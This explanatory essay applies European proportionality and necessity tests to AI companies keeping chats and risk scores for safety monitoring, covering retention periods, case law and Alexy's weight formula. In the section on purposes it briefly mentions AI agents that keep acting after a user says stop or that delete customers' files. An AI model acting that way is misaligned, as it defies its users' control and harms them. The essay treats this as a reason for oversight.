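# European proportionality and necessity tests applied to keeping AI conversations for safety monitoring

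## What AI companies keep for safety monitoring

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), keep records of what people type, what the chatbot answers and who was using it. They do this partly so that users can return to old chats and partly for safety. A small number of people try to use chatbots for fraud, cyberattacks or worse, and the companies look for them by running automated checks on everyone's conversations and storing some of the results. European law treats storing personal data as an interference with privacy, a protected right, even if nobody ever reads the data. A company therefore needs a justification for storing what people tell its chatbot in order to catch the few who misuse it.

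Courts in Luxembourg and Strasbourg have long dealt with a similar question about governments, which required telephone and internet companies to store records about all their customers so that the police could later look up a few of them. To decide whether such a measure is acceptable, the courts roughly ask whether it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the gain justifies the loss of privacy. None of their judgments on these measures concerned a chatbot, so applying the tests to one has to start with what AI companies keep, for how long, and why.

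### The path of a conversation

Suppose a nurse in Lyon asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult. Nurses, novelists and worried parents have good reasons to ask this, but a few people who ask the same question do not.

OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information with the account, and in some cases checks age or identity through outside firms, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). At each visit it also receives the IP address, browser type, time of the request and device identifiers, and works out a rough location. European lawyers call such information traffic data (who communicated, when, from where and by what means) and distinguish it from content (what was said). Companies differ in how precisely they store traffic data. Before saving a location with a chat, Google broadens it to an area of more than three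 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

AI companies also handle the content of conversations. A telephone company can carry a call without knowing what is said, but an AI company's model has to process the user's words to answer them. The company does not have to keep those words afterwards. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI promises this to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), with an exception for images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Ordinary users get a saved history instead. ChatGPT keeps a chat in that history until the user deletes it, while Gemini deletes it automatically after a set time unless the user turns that setting off.

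A classifier, a program that scores a conversation for signs of prohibited or dangerous use, also processes the text. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that, for its most capable models, the company runs classifiers in real time and also has automated systems assess the stored text. The classifier's output is stored as a risk score, and if the score is high enough, the system flags the conversation as a possible breach of the provider's rules. The score is an estimate based on the words alone, so the nurse's question could well score high. OpenAI also generates "abuse monitoring logs" by default when developers use its programming interface (API) to build its models into their own products. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

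A person may read a conversation after it is flagged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the procedure for models on which the company requires at least 30 days' storage by default, even for businesses that otherwise have zero data retention. No employee can read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after a flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Google's human reviewers see a subset of consumer chats, some to judge the quality of answers and some to enforce its terms. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers.

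If the nurse deletes an unflagged chat, Anthropic and OpenAI both remove it from the visible history immediately and from their back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that it may keep the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If a classifier flagged the nurse's question in December 2026, Anthropic could keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five of those years, there would be no text to check the score against. An automated flag is enough to start these periods, and Anthropic lists no shorter period for flags that a reviewer later finds to be mistaken.

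These limits have exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy, and OpenAI reserves similar rights. Courts can also suspend deletion. In 2025 a US court order in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI overrode the company's normal deletion periods, and OpenAI had to explain to users why chats they had deleted might still exist.

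### Current retention periods

The table below gives the published retention periods as of early December 2026. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers its rules for businesses separately, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives more detail about its consumer product. Google (2026) publishes the periods for Workspace, its office software for organisations, in a privacy hub. Anthropic's two retention pages are undated. They supplement a privacy policy that it revised on 9 June 2026 with effect from 8 July, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents.

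| Product | Ordinary conversations | Flagged, or kept for safety | Training, review and feedback | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Deletion within 30 days of the user's request | Text up to 2 years; risk scores up to 7 years | Training data up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; feedback 5 years | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude API | Deletion within 30 days of receipt or generation; zero data retention by agreement | Text up to 2 years; risk scores up to 7 years | Feedback 5 years | Anthropic, undated |
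| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Deletion within 30 days of the user's request; incognito chats within 30 days | Text up to 2 years; risk scores up to 7 years | Feedback 5 years | Anthropic, undated |
| ChatGPT (consumer) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No fixed limit for banned content and accounts | No fixed limit for de-identified training content | OpenAI, 24 August 2026; OpenAI, undated |
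| OpenAI API | Depends on the feature: from no storage to storage until deletion | Abuse monitoring logs up to 30 days, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | No training unless the customer opts in | OpenAI, undated, but refers to a change of 24 September 2026 |
| Gemini apps (consumer) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours for temporary chats or with saving off | No fixed limit where security or abuse prevention requires longer storage | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | Google, notice of 13 October 2026, with answers to questions of 26 October 2026 |
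| Gemini app in Workspace | 18 months by default; the administrator can choose 3 or 36 months; 72 hours with history off | Not in Google's retention table | Feedback up to 18 months | Google, 6 October 2026 |
| Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps | 90 days to indefinite, as the administrator decides | Not in Google's retention table | Feedback up to 18 months | Google, 6 October 2026 |

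Temporary chats are the most informative case because most other reasons for storing a conversation don't apply to them. They do not appear in the user's history, and OpenAI does not use them to improve its models, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". Google keeps its equivalent for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers and the rest of the period to protect itself, its users and the public. Google gives the example of having the chats available after a system failure. OpenAI's limit is ten times as long, although the two companies' products are broadly similar. This does not prove that 30 days is too long, since Google also allows itself longer storage for security and abuse, and the two companies may look for different things. But a company that defends 30 days as necessary would have to explain what it finds after the third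 day.

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies to state a specific period for keeping the text of flagged consumer chats. OpenAI instead lists considerations such as the purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the information and the risk of harm from unauthorised use. A user banned by OpenAI can't tell from that list when their data will be deleted. Seven years is a long time, but a regulator can at least examine a specific figure.

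Anthropic has changed several of its retention periods. It cut the default from 90 days to 30 and the period for feedback from ten years to five. On 28 August 2025 it announced that consumers could choose whether to allow training on their chats, and it extended retention to five years for those who agree. The periods of two years for flagged text and seven years for classification scores have stayed the same through every revision, but the wording on scores has changed in a way that may matter. The older rules applied the seven years to scores "for all products" without mentioning a flag, while the current rules apply them to the scores of chats that the system has flagged. If this is a real narrowing, the great majority of users no longer have scores kept for seven years, although Anthropic's retention pages give no separate period for the scores of unflagged conversations.

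The most recent change lets enterprise customers keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's 23 November report, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). Consumers do not have this option.

### Three purposes

AI companies use the word "safety" for several activities that need different data. A court deciding whether storage is necessary will want to know its purpose, so it helps to consider each activity separately.

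Detecting abusive users and acting against them depends on knowing who a user is, or at least on being able to recognise the same user again. To ban someone, a company must know which account to close, and it needs something that links the two accounts if it is to stop that person from returning under another name. OpenAI lists IP addresses and device identifiers among the data it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, argues that the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, and that a system which checks each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. Some cases involve stolen login details, which show up only as a departure from an account's normal activity. In the gravest cases, a provider may also go to the police.

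Some safety monitoring checks the model's behaviour rather than the user's. AI systems now carry out long tasks with some independence, and they can go wrong in ways the user never asked for. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. An engineer investigating such a failure needs the instructions, the outputs, the actions the model took and the version of the model, but usually not the user's name. One exception is when a provider discovers that its agent has deleted a customer's files and wants to tell that customer. The engineer also needs a common label on the records to follow one agent over several sessions, though a random code would be enough. Removing the name doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because the text may contain other identifying details, such as the ward and hospital a nurse mentioned.

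Training uses conversations to improve models. This doesn't require names either, and Anthropic asks consumers for permission and stores their training data in de-identified form. However, in *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), Anthropic explains that it may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of violations, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". It lists this separately from the case where the user has agreed, so the nurse's conversation could be used for training despite the nurse's refusal if a classifier flagged it.

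Google's and OpenAI's documents also blur the line between preventing harm and improving the service. Google counts "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as protection against harm, but it counts using chats to make its models safer and more accurate as improving its services. OpenAI tells European users that if they have left training enabled, their content helps to improve the models' "general capabilities and safety". People also read conversations for reasons other than safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to rate the chatbot's replies to real users. This is quality control and has little bearing on abuse. The contractors see no usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person, which sometimes reveals roughly where that person lives.

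Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a classifier has to learn from examples of real abuse, and the flagged conversations contain them. Anthropic cites both misuse and "autonomous misbehavior" as reasons to monitor its newer models, and one store of conversations can help detect both. The problem arises when a company justifies the whole store by its most serious use. Keeping a score under a person's account for seven years may help to recognise a repeat offender. But studying the model's mistakes or training a better classifier cannot justify linking the score to the account, since both would work about as well without the link.

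### The Charter, the Convention and the GDPR

Three legal texts govern the question in Europe, and two courts interpret them.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) is the EU's own list of rights. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, and it has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since December 2009. Article 7 protects private life and communications. Article 8 protects personal data as a separate right, and requires anyone who processes such data to do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting either right. The Charter applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, interprets the Charter, usually in response to a question from a national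 court with a pending case. The national court then decides the case using that answer.

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is older than the Charter and covers more countries. Governments signed it in Rome in 1950, and it now binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU that also includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey. Its Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. A person who believes that a state has violated the Convention can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) after trying the national courts, but cannot bring a complaint there against a company such as OpenAI. The Charter links the two systems by providing that its rights have at least the same meaning and scope as the corresponding Convention rights.

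The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is ordinary EU legislation that has applied since May 2018 and binds companies directly, as well as public bodies. It covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a chat, an IP address or a risk score attached to an account. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area, the controller is OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. When an AI company serves a business customer, the customer is usually the controller and the AI company processes data on its behalf. If the AI company also processes the data for its own purposes, it counts as a controller for that processing. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and the Court of Justice interprets it in light of the Charter. The United Kingdom has kept its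 own version since leaving the EU.

Rulings of the EU Court of Justice often apply to AI companies only by analogy. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court held that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when it collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform its users about the contractors. That may well be right, but the case concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, and a regulation for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR.

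Every controller needs one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR. OpenAI and Google rely mainly on legitimate interests to detect abuse where no specific law obliges them to act. Anthropic names the same ground. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that Anthropic also names consent, for users who verify their identity with biometric data, and "vital interests", a ground that normally concerns matters of life and death. Legitimate interests lets a company process data without consent if the processing is necessary for a lawful interest and the user's rights do not override that interest. The nurse in Lyon does not have to agree to the risk score, but Anthropic or OpenAI must be able to show why it needs one.

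## The proportionality test step by step

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, anyone who limits a right must show that the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and serves either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate. To test proportionality, judges ask whether the measure can achieve its aim (suitability), whether something less intrusive would do (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the loss of privacy (proportionality in the strict sense). German administrative law uses the same three steps, and the Court of Justice developed its own version in a 1970 case.

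The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and advises them on new laws, has written guides to the test. Its necessity toolkit, *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017), requires the steps to be taken in order, and if a measure fails one, there is no need to examine the rest. Courts sometimes take several steps together. The examples below all concern laws and public authorities, and whether a company has to pass the same test is a separate question.

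### Law, essence and objective

A measure has a basis in law only if people can find the text that permits it and foresee from that text the circumstances in which the authorities may act, although a suspect need not be able to predict the day the police will tap a phone. The EDPS's second guide, *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019), gives the Strasbourg Court's judgment in *Benedik v. Slovenia* as an example of failure. Police investigating the sharing of child abuse images had obtained the identity of the internet subscriber behind an IP address. The law they relied on was unclear and offered too little protection against arbitrary use, so the court found a violation despite the gravity of the crime, without asking whether the aim was legitimate or the measure proportionate.

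Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats longer "as necessary to combat violations", wording that would probably be too open-ended in a statute. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) advises lawmakers to avoid catch-all wording such as "any other relevant data" when a law lists the data it covers.

A measure violates the essence of a right if it empties the right of content, so that people can no longer exercise it. No aim can justify such a measure. The best-known ruling on this is *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called *Schrems I*. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected that Facebook was sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The European Commission had approved such transfers in 2000 under an arrangement called Safe Harbour.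 The Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid. It described legislation that gives public authorities generalised access to the content of communications as "compromising the essence of the fundamental right to respect for private life". It added that a law which gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data violates the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

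Stalla-Bourdillon (2015), in *Weber, DRI and Schrems*, traces the passage about "content" to *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment on a law that made telephone and internet companies store traffic data. The Court found that this law left the essence of private life intact because it did not let the authorities learn what people had said. In *Schrems I*, the Court reached the opposite conclusion about laws that do let the authorities learn this.

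An AI company stores the content of conversations, so defenders of the practice cannot use the argument that protected telephone records from the essence objection. But the *Schrems I* passage concerns legislation and access by public authorities, whereas the nurse in Lyon chose to send her question to the company. A court would have to go well beyond *Schrems I* to hold that a provider's own safety monitoring destroys the essence of privacy. The objection would be much stronger if a state could search all the stored conversations at will.

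Courts rarely decide a case on the essence of the right, and the EDPS's proportionality guidelines acknowledge that the case law is thin. One reason is that finding a violation of the essence rules out every later version of the measure that does the same thing, however good its safeguards. If a court instead finds the measure unnecessary, it still strikes down the law, but the legislature can pass a narrower one, and the judges do not have to define the core of the right. Even in *Schrems I*, the Court could have reached the same result without its passage on the essence. It held the Commission's decision invalid because the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection, and it did so without examining the Safe Harbour principles themselves. The essence passage may still be the most important sentence in the judgment, and a commentator on Verfassungsblog,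 a website on constitutional law, calls it the main finding.

The next requirement, an objective of general interest, is easier to meet. The Court of Justice has accepted the fight against terrorism and serious crime, and has treated the protection of intellectual property as a legitimate aim. An objective can still fail if it does not match the measure. When the Commission proposed publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, the EDPS agreed that public scrutiny of spending was a legitimate aim, but did not accept that publication could make up for inspections the authorities could no longer afford.

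The same dispute shows why the objective has to be precise. The EDPS said recipients' names would be indispensable if the public was meant to check what recipients did with the money, but less obviously so if it was meant to check how EU institutions spent their budget. An AI company that cites "safety" would have to say which of its activities it means, since the EDPS's toolkit requires a separate justification for each objective.

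### Suitability and necessity

A measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim at least in part. Most measures pass. In a 2018 judgment, the Court of Justice questioned the suitability of personality tests that Hungarian authorities had used to assess an asylum seeker's claim to be gay. It accepted that a report based on such tests could be suitable only if its methods were reliable by international scientific standards. It added that even if the tests had some value, they gave only an approximate indication and were not essential for assessing the man's statements, while the intrusion was particularly serious. A classifier's risk score is also an approximate indication, so a provider would need some evidence that high scores go with real abuse. However, the tests were far more intimate than the scoring of a chat.

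Most of the serious argument is about necessity. The Court of Justice holds that limits on the protection of personal data may apply only so far as is *strictly* necessary. The EDPS takes "strictly" to mean that each part of a measure needs its own justification, including each category of data, each group of people and the length of storage. A provider might therefore be able to justify keeping the text of a flagged chat but not the user's location. The EDPS also concludes that usefulness, convenience and low cost are not enough, and that judges leave the legislature less freedom to choose. The toolkit says that the same standard applies in law enforcement and in the commercial sector.

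In *Schecke* (2010), the Court found that an earlier version of the farm subsidy rules failed this step. The rules required every recipient's name and the amount received to be published online. The EU institutions had not considered limiting publication according to how much aid someone had received, how often, or for how long. Such limits, alone or combined, might have served transparency with less harm to privacy, so the rules went further than necessary where they applied to individuals.

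The Court and the EDPS have described differently how effective a less intrusive alternative must be. In *Schecke* the Court looked for measures that would "still contribute effectively" to the aim. Under the EDPS's 2025 guidance, which follows a later judgment, the test is whether other means could reasonably achieve the aim "just as effectively". Suppose an AI company could delete flagged conversations after six months instead of two years and still catch nineteen out of twenty repeat offenders. The shorter period looks like a real alternative under the earlier wording. Under the later wording, the company can reply that it would miss the twentieth offender, though the word "reasonably" leaves some room to argue. Almost any cut in storage makes monitoring somewhat less effective, so strictly requiring equal effectiveness would let many long retention periods pass this step and leave them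 to be assessed at the final one.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Even the least intrusive way to achieve an aim can interfere too seriously with people's rights. Proportionality in the strict sense weighs the importance of the objective against the seriousness of the interference. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted the names of anyone who had activated a SIM card in the stolen phone over 12 days. The Court of Justice found that the interference was not serious, because names and addresses alone revealed little about anyone's private life, so investigating an ordinary crime could justify it. Only the fight against serious crime can justify a serious interference, so if the police had wanted months of location data, they would have had to show that the theft was a serious crime.

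The EDPS has drawn from the case law several factors that affect how serious an interference is. They include how sensitive the data are, how many people are affected, how many have access to the data, how much the data reveal about private lives, whether people know about the processing, and whether a computer applies pre-set criteria to them. As a rule of thumb, the EDPS expects an interference to be serious if it meets two or more of the criteria that European regulators use to identify high-risk processing. Those criteria include scoring people, monitoring them systematically, handling highly personal data and working on a large scale. Safety monitoring of a popular chatbot meets all four. If a law required such monitoring, the EDPS would very likely call the interference serious and expect a weighty objective and detailed safeguards.

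### The Convention's version

Article 8(2) of the Convention sets out a shorter test: an interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue one of a closed list of aims, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The first condition works much as it does under the Charter, whose interpreters borrowed it from the Strasbourg court. The permitted aims are national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of the rights and freedoms of others. This list is so broad that courts almost always find a legitimate aim, according to *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on surveillance law.

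Most cases therefore depend on the third condition. "Necessary" here means more than useful but less than indispensable. The state must show that the interference meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate to its aim, and that the reasons for it are relevant and sufficient. A reason is relevant if it bears on the aim, and sufficient if it is strong enough to justify the extent of the intrusion. For example, the fact that crime is a problem is a relevant reason for almost any police database, but it is sufficient to justify very few of them.

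The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life*, a toolkit for officials, illustrates the difference with *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. The police had kept the DNA samples and fingerprints of people who had been acquitted or had their charges dropped. The law allowed this, and preventing crime was a permitted aim, but the rule made no exception for them, and the Strasbourg Court found it disproportionate. A narrower measure can pass, as in *M.S. v. Sweden*, cited in UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 8 of the ECHR*. A clinic had sent a patient's medical records to the office deciding her compensation claim, and the court accepted the disclosure because it was limited in effect and subject to safeguards.

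The Strasbourg Court also allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", which is some freedom to judge what their country needs. The margin varies with the state's aim and the importance of the right. In *S. and Marper* the court held that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. The margin reflects an international court's respect for governments, so an AI company could not claim one for its own decisions.

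Article 52(3) of the Charter makes Strasbourg's protection of corresponding Convention rights a minimum that EU law may exceed. Article 7 of the Charter corresponds directly to Article 8 of the Convention. The separate right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter has no exact counterpart in the Convention, so Strasbourg judgments are relevant to it but not conclusive.

The Charter is stricter than the European Convention on Human Rights in two respects, so a measure that satisfies the Strasbourg Court may still fail before the Court of Justice. Under the Charter, any processing of personal data that a law requires limits the right to data protection. The Strasbourg Court looks at the context, although it too treats a public authority's storage of information about someone's private life as an interference. The Court of Justice also applies strict necessity to every limit on data protection,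 while the Strasbourg Court reserves it for certain situations, such as secret surveillance.

The Convention has no separate essence step, but the Strasbourg Court has used the idea. *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a Russian law that made internet services store their users' communications and help the authorities decrypt them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the court found that direct, generalised access without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of private life. The court reached this view while deciding that the law was not necessary in a democratic society, rather than treating the essence as a prior question. Verfassungsblog's *The European Court of Human Rights Protects the Right to Encrypted Communication* (2024) points out that the court could have ruled generally on blanket storage of the content of communications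 but did not. The judgment therefore leaves open the question that would matter most for stored AI conversations.

### A worked example: fingerprints in passports

In *Michael Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the Court of Justice applied nearly the whole Charter test to one measure. Schwarz applied to the German city of Bochum for a passport but refused to give his fingerprints. An EU regulation required passports to store two fingerprints on a secure chip, so the city rejected his application. He sued, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether the requirement was valid.

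The Court first rejected consent as a justification, because people who need a passport to travel are not free to refuse fingerprinting. It then moved quickly through the early steps of the test. The regulation provided the legal basis. Its aims were to prevent passport forgery and the use of passports by anyone other than the holder, and so to prevent illegal entry into the EU. Nobody had argued that fingerprinting violated the essence of a right, and the Court addressed the point in a single paragraph.

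Schwarz's main argument on suitability was that fingerprint matching makes mistakes. No two digital copies of the same print are identical, so a system will sometimes accept an impostor and sometimes reject the rightful holder. The Court replied that the method did not have to be wholly reliable. It was enough that matching significantly reduced the chance of accepting an impostor. A failed match also did not lead automatically to refusal at the border, but prompted an officer to check the traveller more closely. Because this reasoning depended partly on what happened after an error, it would make a mistaken flag on a chatbot account easier to defend if the flag only prompted a careful human review than if it automatically closed the account or started a two-year retention period.

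On necessity, the Court observed that two fingerprints are not intimate, since other people can usually see them, and that taking them causes no particular discomfort. The only real alternative anyone had raised was an iris scan, and nothing in the file suggested that it would intrude less. Iris recognition was also less advanced at the time and considerably more expensive, which made it less suitable for general use. The remark about expense is hard to reconcile with the EDPS's later toolkit, which would consider savings only in the final weighing. The Court's method also favoured the regulation, because it compared fingerprints only with the one alternative raised and concluded that it had "not been made aware" of anything better.

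The outcome also depended on where the fingerprints were stored. The German court worried that governments might gather them in a central database and use them to investigate crimes or follow people. The Court of Justice agreed that fingerprints could be used this way. But the regulation allowed storage only in the passport itself, which belongs to the holder, and allowed the prints to be used only to verify the document and the holder's identity. It gave no legal basis for a central database, and any law that created one would need a separate challenge. *Schwarz* therefore gives little support to a company that keeps identifying data about all its users on its own servers.

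The Court found the fingerprint requirement suitable and no more than necessary, and it upheld the regulation without separately asking whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

### Alexy's weight formula

What would that last question involve? Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has given the most exact answer. His starting point is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He later turned this into a formula. For privacy against safety, it reads:

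Weight of privacy relative to safety = (Iₚ × Aₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₛ × Aₛ × Rₛ)

Iₚ is how seriously the measure interferes with privacy, and Iₛ is how much safety would suffer without it. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). The values double because Alexy thinks the force of a right grows faster and faster as the interference deepens. Aₚ and Aₛ are the abstract importance of the two principles, and they cancel out if equal. Rₚ and Rₛ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, which is 1 if they are certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. Privacy prevails if the result is above 1, and safety prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

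Storing the nurse's risk score under her account for seven years can serve as an example, with invented but reasonable values. The interference with her privacy is moderate (2) and certain (1). Missing a dangerous repeat offender would be serious (4), but it is only plausible (½) that seven-year-old scores help to catch one. If privacy and safety matter equally in the abstract, the result is (2 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. If a judge calls the interference serious, because the score suggests an interest in poisoning someone and no text remains that could correct that impression, the result rises to 2 and privacy outweighs safety. If instead the company proves that old scores do catch offenders, the result falls to ½ and safety outweighs privacy.

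Critics consider this sensitivity a fatal weakness. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), argued that no rational standards exist for such weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or follow habit. He also feared that rights would lose their special force once courts treated them as values to trade against public goals. Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), objected that balancing assumes a common scale for things that can't be measured on one, and that it appears neutral while hiding the moral argument a court should have openly. On this view, the judge in the example decides the outcome first and then chooses the 2 or the 4.

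Alexy replied to Habermas with cases in which some rankings are plainly better than others. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their business, and the health risks of smoking are grave. Someone who called the warnings a serious interference and the risks trivial would be wrong. The numbers in the formula stand for judgments that a court must defend with reasons. The formula shows which judgments the court needs but, like ordinary logic, doesn't supply its own premises.

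This answers the objection that all weighing is arbitrary, but it helps least in the middle of the scale, where reasonable people could call the same interference moderate or serious. Much safety monitoring of AI conversations probably falls there. Neither European court calculates a quotient, and nothing in the case law suggests that either should. The formula is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. In the nurse's case, the two disputed values are how serious the interference is, which requires a moral and legal judgment, and whether old scores catch anyone, which is a factual question the company could investigate.

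### The evidence a measure needs

The EDPS's two guides set out what anyone proposing a measure should be able to prove. The necessity toolkit begins with a full description of what data the measure covers, whose they are, who handles and sees them, for what exact purpose and for how long. The proposer then has to show, with verifiable facts or statistics, that the problem exists and that neither existing measures nor less intrusive ones would solve it. Retention periods need objective criteria and should differ between types of data according to how much each contributes to the aim.

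In the final weighing, the proportionality guidelines compare how much the measure would add to existing measures in achieving its objective with how deeply it would affect the people concerned and society as a whole. If only the benefits or only the harms are known, a sound weighing may be impossible. Where some effects remain uncertain, the guidelines suggest choosing a tested tool over one whose false positives and false negatives nobody has fully measured. They also call for a written report on the weighing and for keeping the documents behind it. A measure that fails the test may become proportionate with added safeguards.

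The EDPS expects statistics to be relevant to the specific purpose of a measure, however large the numbers are. In 2011 it reviewed a proposal to collect data on air passengers to fight terrorism and serious crime. The Commission's supporting documents cited 14,000 criminal offences per 100,000 inhabitants in 2007. The EDPS found this figure useless because it covered every kind of crime, while the measure was meant to combat only a few. An AI company would make the same mistake if it defended storing flagged conversations for two years by citing the total number of accounts it had banned. Many of those bans might be for spam, and the total would not show how often an investigator had needed a conversation more than a few weeks old. Better evidence would be the number of serious cases that the company solved with older conversations and would otherwise have missed, along with the number of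 innocent users whose chats it kept.

The guides are written for EU lawmakers and do not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which the EDPS does not supervise. The EDPS also presents them as a method and says they do not give a final verdict on any particular measure. They still fill a gap left by *Schwarz*, because a court that considers only the alternatives put before it depends on someone knowing enough to propose them. A chatbot user could suggest deleting flagged conversations after six months, but only the provider has the records that would show what it would lose by doing so.

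## Whether the tests bind a private company

Under Article 51(1), the Charter applies only to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The Convention binds only states, so neither directly binds OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The wording of Article 52(1) doesn't fit companies either, since it requires limits on rights to be "provided for by law", and a company's retention policy is not a law.

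The tests still apply to companies, mainly through the GDPR, because the Court of Justice reads it in the light of the Charter. States must also protect people from intrusion by private parties, a few Charter rights apply directly between private parties, and some laws push companies to monitor their users.

### Legitimate interests after *Meta Platforms*

AI companies mostly rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground for detecting abuse, and the leading judgment on that ground is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority objected in 2019 that users had not validly consented. Meta sued, and a German court asked the Court of Justice which of the GDPR's grounds could justify the practice.

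The Court treated the interest, the need for the data and the weighing against users' rights as three separate conditions, and a company must meet all of them. The company also has to prove that the processing is lawful and tell users what the interest is when it collects their data.

Most companies can show a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on this legal ground for consultation in October 2024. They require an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. A purely commercial interest can qualify, as Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) notes, citing a ruling on a Dutch tennis association. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models gives developing a chatbot and improving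 the detection of threats to an information system as examples of legitimate interests. A company that wants to stop people from using its chatbot to plan a poisoning should easily meet this requirement.

It has to be careful about how it describes that interest, though. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that sharing information with the police to prevent, detect and prosecute crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest for a private company, because it is unrelated to the company's commercial activity. An AI company can reply that it is protecting its own product from misuse, and that under the GDPR it can also rely on the interests of third parties, such as the intended victim. That reply is reasonable, but less convincing the more the company's purpose resembles general crime prevention. The two purposes are hard to separate in practice because much misuse is also a crime. AIG,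 an insurer, told the EDPB that its draft made an artificial distinction between preventing fraud and dealing with criminal offences.

The Charter most clearly influences the second condition, necessity. The Court asked whether a company could reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less, and it named Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter among those rights. The EDPS's 2025 guidance uses the same wording for legislation. In its formal answer, the Court added that a company may process the data only so far as is strictly necessary. It accepted network security as a legitimate interest of Meta but told the German court to check whether securing Facebook required data from outside the network. An AI company would face a similar question about each kind of data it attaches to a flagged conversation. For example, a reviewer needs the text of the nurse's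 question to judge it, but probably doesn't need her location within Lyon.

The EDPB's draft is also strict about fraud. A company should specify the type of fraud it wants to prevent and the data it needs, according to the National Law Review. CIPL (2024), a think tank that works with companies on data policy, called the draft's reading of the GDPR overly restrictive and said companies need flexibility because threats keep changing. This objection has some merit for AI, since no company can list in advance every way people will misuse a new model. But a company can still name the harms it is looking for and update the list.

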